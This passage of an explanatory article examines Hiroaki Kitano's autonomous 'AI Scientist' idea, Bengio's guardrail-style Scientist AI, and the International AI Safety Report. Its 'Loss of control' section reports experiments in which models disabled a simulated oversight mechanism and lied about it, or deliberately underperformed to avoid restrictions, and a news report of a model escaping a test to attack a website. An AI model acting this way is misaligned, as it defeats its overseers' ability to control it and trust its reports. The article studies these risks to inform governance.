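People can still control a laboratory without understanding everything it finds. They can check which genes and chemicals a robot orders and test a machine's predictions in a separate laboratory. Kitano also wanted his system to store every hypothesis, including the rejected ones, together with the tests and their results, which would be a more complete record than most human laboratories keep. In 2016 he suggested combining automatic records with a blockchain, a ledger that is hard to alter afterwards, to prevent fabrication.

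The larger difficulty is that there would be too much to review. King's Genesis is meant to run 1,000 cycles a day. If a person needed ten minutes to review each one, the laboratory would need about 21 reviewers working eight hours every day. At the same rate, one person working those hours would need about 57 years to review a million experiments. Monitors would have to check samples or let other software choose what they look at. Both are common in industry, but a sample tends to miss a single dangerous result among thousands of dull ones.

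### A race with common rules

The international rules that Kitano predicted in 2021 are hard to reconcile with the race he described in 2019. A government that expects the first AI Scientist to bring an overwhelming advantage has a reason to hide its progress and resist any rule that slows it down. Kitano also expected some systems to run in isolation, depending on who owned the data and the resulting intellectual property, which would make them harder to inspect. The Moonshot proposal contains the same conflict. It promised that laboratories would share protocols and data faster, which would help others reproduce experiments, but it also promised the developer exclusive knowledge.

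Military funders took an early interest in the field. A grant from the US Office of Naval Research Global to the Alan Turing Institute in Britain partly supported Kitano's 2021 paper. The grant makes his remark about national security easy to believe, though it doesn't show that the navy influenced his views.

Rivals sometimes agree on limits when they fear the same disaster, and a country in the lead may have more say in the rules. The expense Kitano points to also helps, because a few large facilities are easier to regulate than thousands of small ones. Unfortunately, he also wants miniature equipment and cheap experiments, and if he gets them, more people will be able to afford an AI Scientist, which will make regulation harder.

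Governments have started to cooperate on easier matters. Daws (2026) reported in *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research* that 17 countries had endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, a research agenda that covers access to data, computing and integrity. Countries can share data and still compete, but it would be much harder for them to agree on what their AI systems must not look for, especially if each suspected the others of looking for it anyway.

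### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system nearly opposite in design to Kitano's, though it has almost the same name. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it, but it would have no goals of its own and very little ability to act.

The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. The second part gives its answers as probabilities, so the system stays uncertain when several theories fit the data instead of confidently picking one. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Bengio compared such a system to scientific laws, which make predictions without favouring any outcome. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio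 says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks*, that his new research had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin".

Scientist AI could help researchers by suggesting hypotheses and informative experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for a more autonomous machine. Before a robot ran an experiment, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the experiment would cause serious harm, and block it if that probability exceeded a limit set by people. This directly addresses the danger that Kitano's 2021 paper leaves out, because the guardrail has no project of its own to protect.

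Kitano could reply that science needs action, because his machine learns by running experiments. If a person has to approve each one, the search slows to human speed. If the guardrail approves them automatically, the laboratory as a whole is an autonomous agent again, though a safer one. Exploration also takes the machine where data are scarce, so estimates of harm will be least reliable there. A strict limit would block much of the exploration Kitano wants, but a loose one would let some dangerous experiments through.

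Kitano's concern about owners also applies to Bengio's proposal. A system that answers honestly can tell a malicious user how to make a poison, unless someone controls who may ask and what it may answer. If the guardrail works, it is a clear improvement on a human monitor alone for a machine that runs experiments at scale, but nobody has yet shown that it works for research as open-ended as Kitano's.

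### Safeguards before autonomy

In *Risks of AI Scientists*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) accept that AI agents will do laboratory work, but they want developers to put safety ahead of greater autonomy. They warn that a user may openly ask for something dangerous or split a dangerous project into harmless-looking requests. A user with a good aim may also get an unintended toxic by-product. Kitano's emphasis on the owner's intentions does not cover this last case.

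They recommend three kinds of protection. People who use these agents should have training and face oversight, developers should align the agents with human intentions, and the agents should learn from feedback about the effects of their actions. Kitano's ethical guidelines and human monitors belong mainly to the first kind.

His position is closer to theirs than the title of their paper suggests. He expected automation to come before autonomy, which gives people time to learn how the machines fail, and he wanted stricter rules as autonomy increased. He could add that engineers cannot test a safeguard properly without a system to test it on, and that a delay can also harm people if it holds up a treatment. Misuse does not require much autonomy, since a semi-autonomous machine that follows orders well may be more useful to a poisoner than one that chooses its own research questions.

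Kitano would let the rules develop as AI gains autonomy, while Tang and colleagues want protections in place first. His approach is reasonable for most research, since a failed yeast experiment does little harm and researchers can learn from it. It is a poor fit for work on viruses or toxins, where the first serious mistake could be irreversible.

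## What does he do as an adviser on AI safety?

Kitano is an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, the Japanese government and several international bodies. He does most of this work in meetings or in comments on drafts, so it is much easier to find out which posts he has held than what he said in them.

### How the safety report is made

The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that governments held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the British government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024). An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026.

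Bengio (2025) wrote in his foreword to the first of two shorter "Key Updates" that the field moves too fast for one publication a year. That update, from October 2025, covered new capabilities and their risks, and the second, from November, covered risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked.

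More than 30 independent experts wrote the 2026 edition, and outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then sent a full draft to a group of senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by about 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union.

The British government set out the panel's powers in a statement of principles and procedures, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), named after an earlier title of the report. The panel meets at least twice for each report, with Bengio as chair, and comments on drafts. Bengio tries to reach consensus but makes the final decision on the content, including the wording. Members who still disagree with the near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

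Those rules covered the two versions of the first report. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues described the panel's role as "technical feedback only" and said the writers had full discretion. The report makes no policy recommendations. Panel members' role also includes sharing and promoting the findings in their home countries, according to the British government's membership list, *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*.

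A member can therefore point out a mistake or put an objection on record, but cannot block a finding.

### Kitano's part in it

On 1 February 2024, the British government announced the panel in *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* and named Kitano, Japan's nominee, among its 32 members. The panel was to advise on both the interim version and the first full edition. Kitano was still Japan's nominee on the membership list of 4 July 2025, and the latest dated record of his service is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which includes him in its author list. Both Key Updates came out between that membership list and the 2026 report, so he was presumably a member at the time, though that does not mean he worked on them.

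The report's author list combines writers, advisers and panel members, so Kitano appears as an author even though other people wrote it. Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. No record of Kitano's advice is public, so an outsider cannot tell whether it changed the report.

### A company executive among officials

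Most of the 31 people on the July 2025 list work for governments, public agencies, universities or research institutes. Only Kitano and Mexico's nominee, José Ramón López Portillo of LobsterTel, appear to hold posts at commercial companies.

There are reasons to be uneasy about Kitano's role as an adviser. Sony develops AI and has a commercial interest in how governments regulate it, and Kitano wants to build a kind of system whose risks the report assesses. The 2026 edition's description of the panel lists the countries and organisations that nominated its members but not the members' employers, so readers may not realise that some of the advice comes from industry. The 2024 principles call for openness about contributors' interests, but the membership list gives only job titles, and the job it lists for Kitano is one he had left three months earlier.

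Other scientific bodies ask their members for more disclosure of interests. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* compares several. The European Medicines Agency puts its members' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and a standing committee of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews confidential forms. The article is about a different panel, but any of these methods would work here too.

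However, Kitano has been both an AI researcher and a biologist, which is useful for checking a chapter on biological weapons. Companies comment on the report in any case, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition. Officials also have interests, since their governments want AI investment. The writers can ignore his advice. The chance that he could bend the report towards Sony's interests seems small, but a proper declaration of his interests would take almost no effort and would remove most of the doubt.

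### AI in research

The 2026 edition is based on evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems could review literature, suggest hypotheses and help fix problems in laboratory work. With high-level guidance from people, the systems had designed new proteins for medical use that researchers then validated in a laboratory. They had also discovered algorithms more efficient than ones people had long used.

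Such advances often depended more on combining a model well with other systems than on having the newest one. This fits Kitano's 2021 design, in which the AI Scientist is a collection of programs and machines. The report also describes agents that automate the cycle of designing and testing proteins. This is a closed loop in his sense, though people still choose the goal.

The writers were more cautious about AI working independently. They reported that most experts thought AI could not carry out a project lasting several days by itself or solve mathematical and scientific problems that needed novel insight. The proofs of November 2026 have made the second judgement out of date, at least in mathematics.

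### Biological misuse

Kitano expected AI Scientists to be expensive, which would limit how many people could use one to do harm, but evidence in the 2026 edition suggests that some of the dangerous parts are already cheap.

One study found that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Researchers also used a biological AI model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, although it infects bacteria, not people.

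Specialised biological tools are less well protected than chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that judged 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools to have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open source. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent of 375 biological tools. In one early demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to a program meant to make molecules less toxic so that it made them more toxic instead.

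Kitano's main safeguard, a human commander who watches the system, doesn't cover someone who downloads an open tool and runs it privately. His argument about cost still has some force, because a novice must obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures to turn a design into a weapon. The report treats the size of these barriers as an open question. Early studies found that AI gave novices little or no significant help, but a more recent one found substantial help with harmless tasks chosen to resemble weapons work.

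The report also discusses screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would catch some attempts regardless of what software the buyer used or whether a person or a robot placed the order.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. They concluded that the systems of 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. Some experts consider such a scenario implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as a possible result.

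To undermine human control, an AI system would need the ability to do so, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Of these, Kitano has written mostly about the setting, in particular who owns the machine and who supervises it. He cites cost and international rules as reasons for not fearing a robot takeover, but these have little to do with whether a machine might work against its supervisors.

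The report describes experiments on this. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted. In others, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. The results show that a supervisor cannot simply trust a system's reports, but they do not show that a laboratory's AI would behave like this, because researchers set up the situations deliberately and the models often failed in basic ways or got caught.

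The report also makes a distinction useful to anyone planning an autonomous laboratory, between how critical a system's surroundings are, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. An AI Scientist would need wide access to resources, including robots, computing power and perhaps a budget. Its owner could still restrict its permissions, for instance by letting it plan any experiment but requiring a person to approve purchases of hazardous material. That would be compatible with Kitano's plan to hand over decisions gradually.

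In July 2026, after the writers had finished, an OpenAI model broke out of a closed test and attacked another company's website, according to Japan Today's *Has AI become too powerful to control?*. That month Bengio, who now also co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, said on the release of the panel's preliminary report that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In 2021 Kitano had covered the danger from malicious users much more fully than the danger from AI acting on its own.

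The two men differ less on remedies. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the January 2025 edition for concentrating on technical ways to reduce risk. Kitano's own safeguards, such as ethical guidelines, are mostly social. The 2026 edition recognises the need for both technical and social measures. It recommends no particular law, but finds that several layers of protection are more robust than one.

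### The UN, the OECD and Singapore

In October 2023 Kitano joined the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 38 experts from 33 countries, and became co-chair of one of its working groups. In a statement published by OIST, he compared the arrival of AI to a new industrial revolution and said the "proper development and governance" of such technologies, including AI Scientists, was crucial. He did not name a rule he wanted or a kind of research he would forbid.

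In February 2026, the UN appointed Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo to its newer scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, according to the Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory. Matsuo also chairs the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, of which Kitano is a member.

Kitano is also a member of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, where his profile lists his stakeholder type as "Business". The OECD contributed four scenarios to the safety report for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. There is no public evidence of whether Kitano helped develop them.

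His advisory work began before ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI policy. Singapore formed an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data in 2018, and in March 2022 Sony AI (2022) announced that the country's communications minister had reappointed him to it for three years.

### Advising Japan

Kitano has sat on Japan's AI Strategy Council since May 2023. The Cabinet Office's membership list, *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*, has eight names. He did not attend the meeting on 22 May 2024, when the council had a paper on the approach to AI regulation before it, according to the minutes, *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024). He is also missing from the attendance list for the council's 2 August joint meeting with a group studying the legal framework for AI, in the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), though neither absence shows what he thinks of regulation.

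By 2025 he was also on the government's expert panel on AI strategy, and he attended its second meeting in person on 4 November, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Executives are much more common there than on the safety panel. Seven of the 16 listed members work for companies, not counting two law firm partners.

Sony CSL describes Kitano as a member of Japan's AI Safety Institute, while the World Economic Forum calls him an adviser to it. Neither explains what he does there.

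In May 2025 Kitano gave the keynote speech at a Tokyo workshop of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group linked to the OECD. More than 170 people from 41 countries took part. The ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* doesn't describe his speech, but it summarises the discussions that followed. One group proposed a detailed map of the world's AI governance frameworks, because people who have to apply the frameworks struggle to see where they agree or conflict. Another discussed open-source AI, for which tools to ensure safe use are still being developed, and agreed to start by finding gaps in the existing tools.
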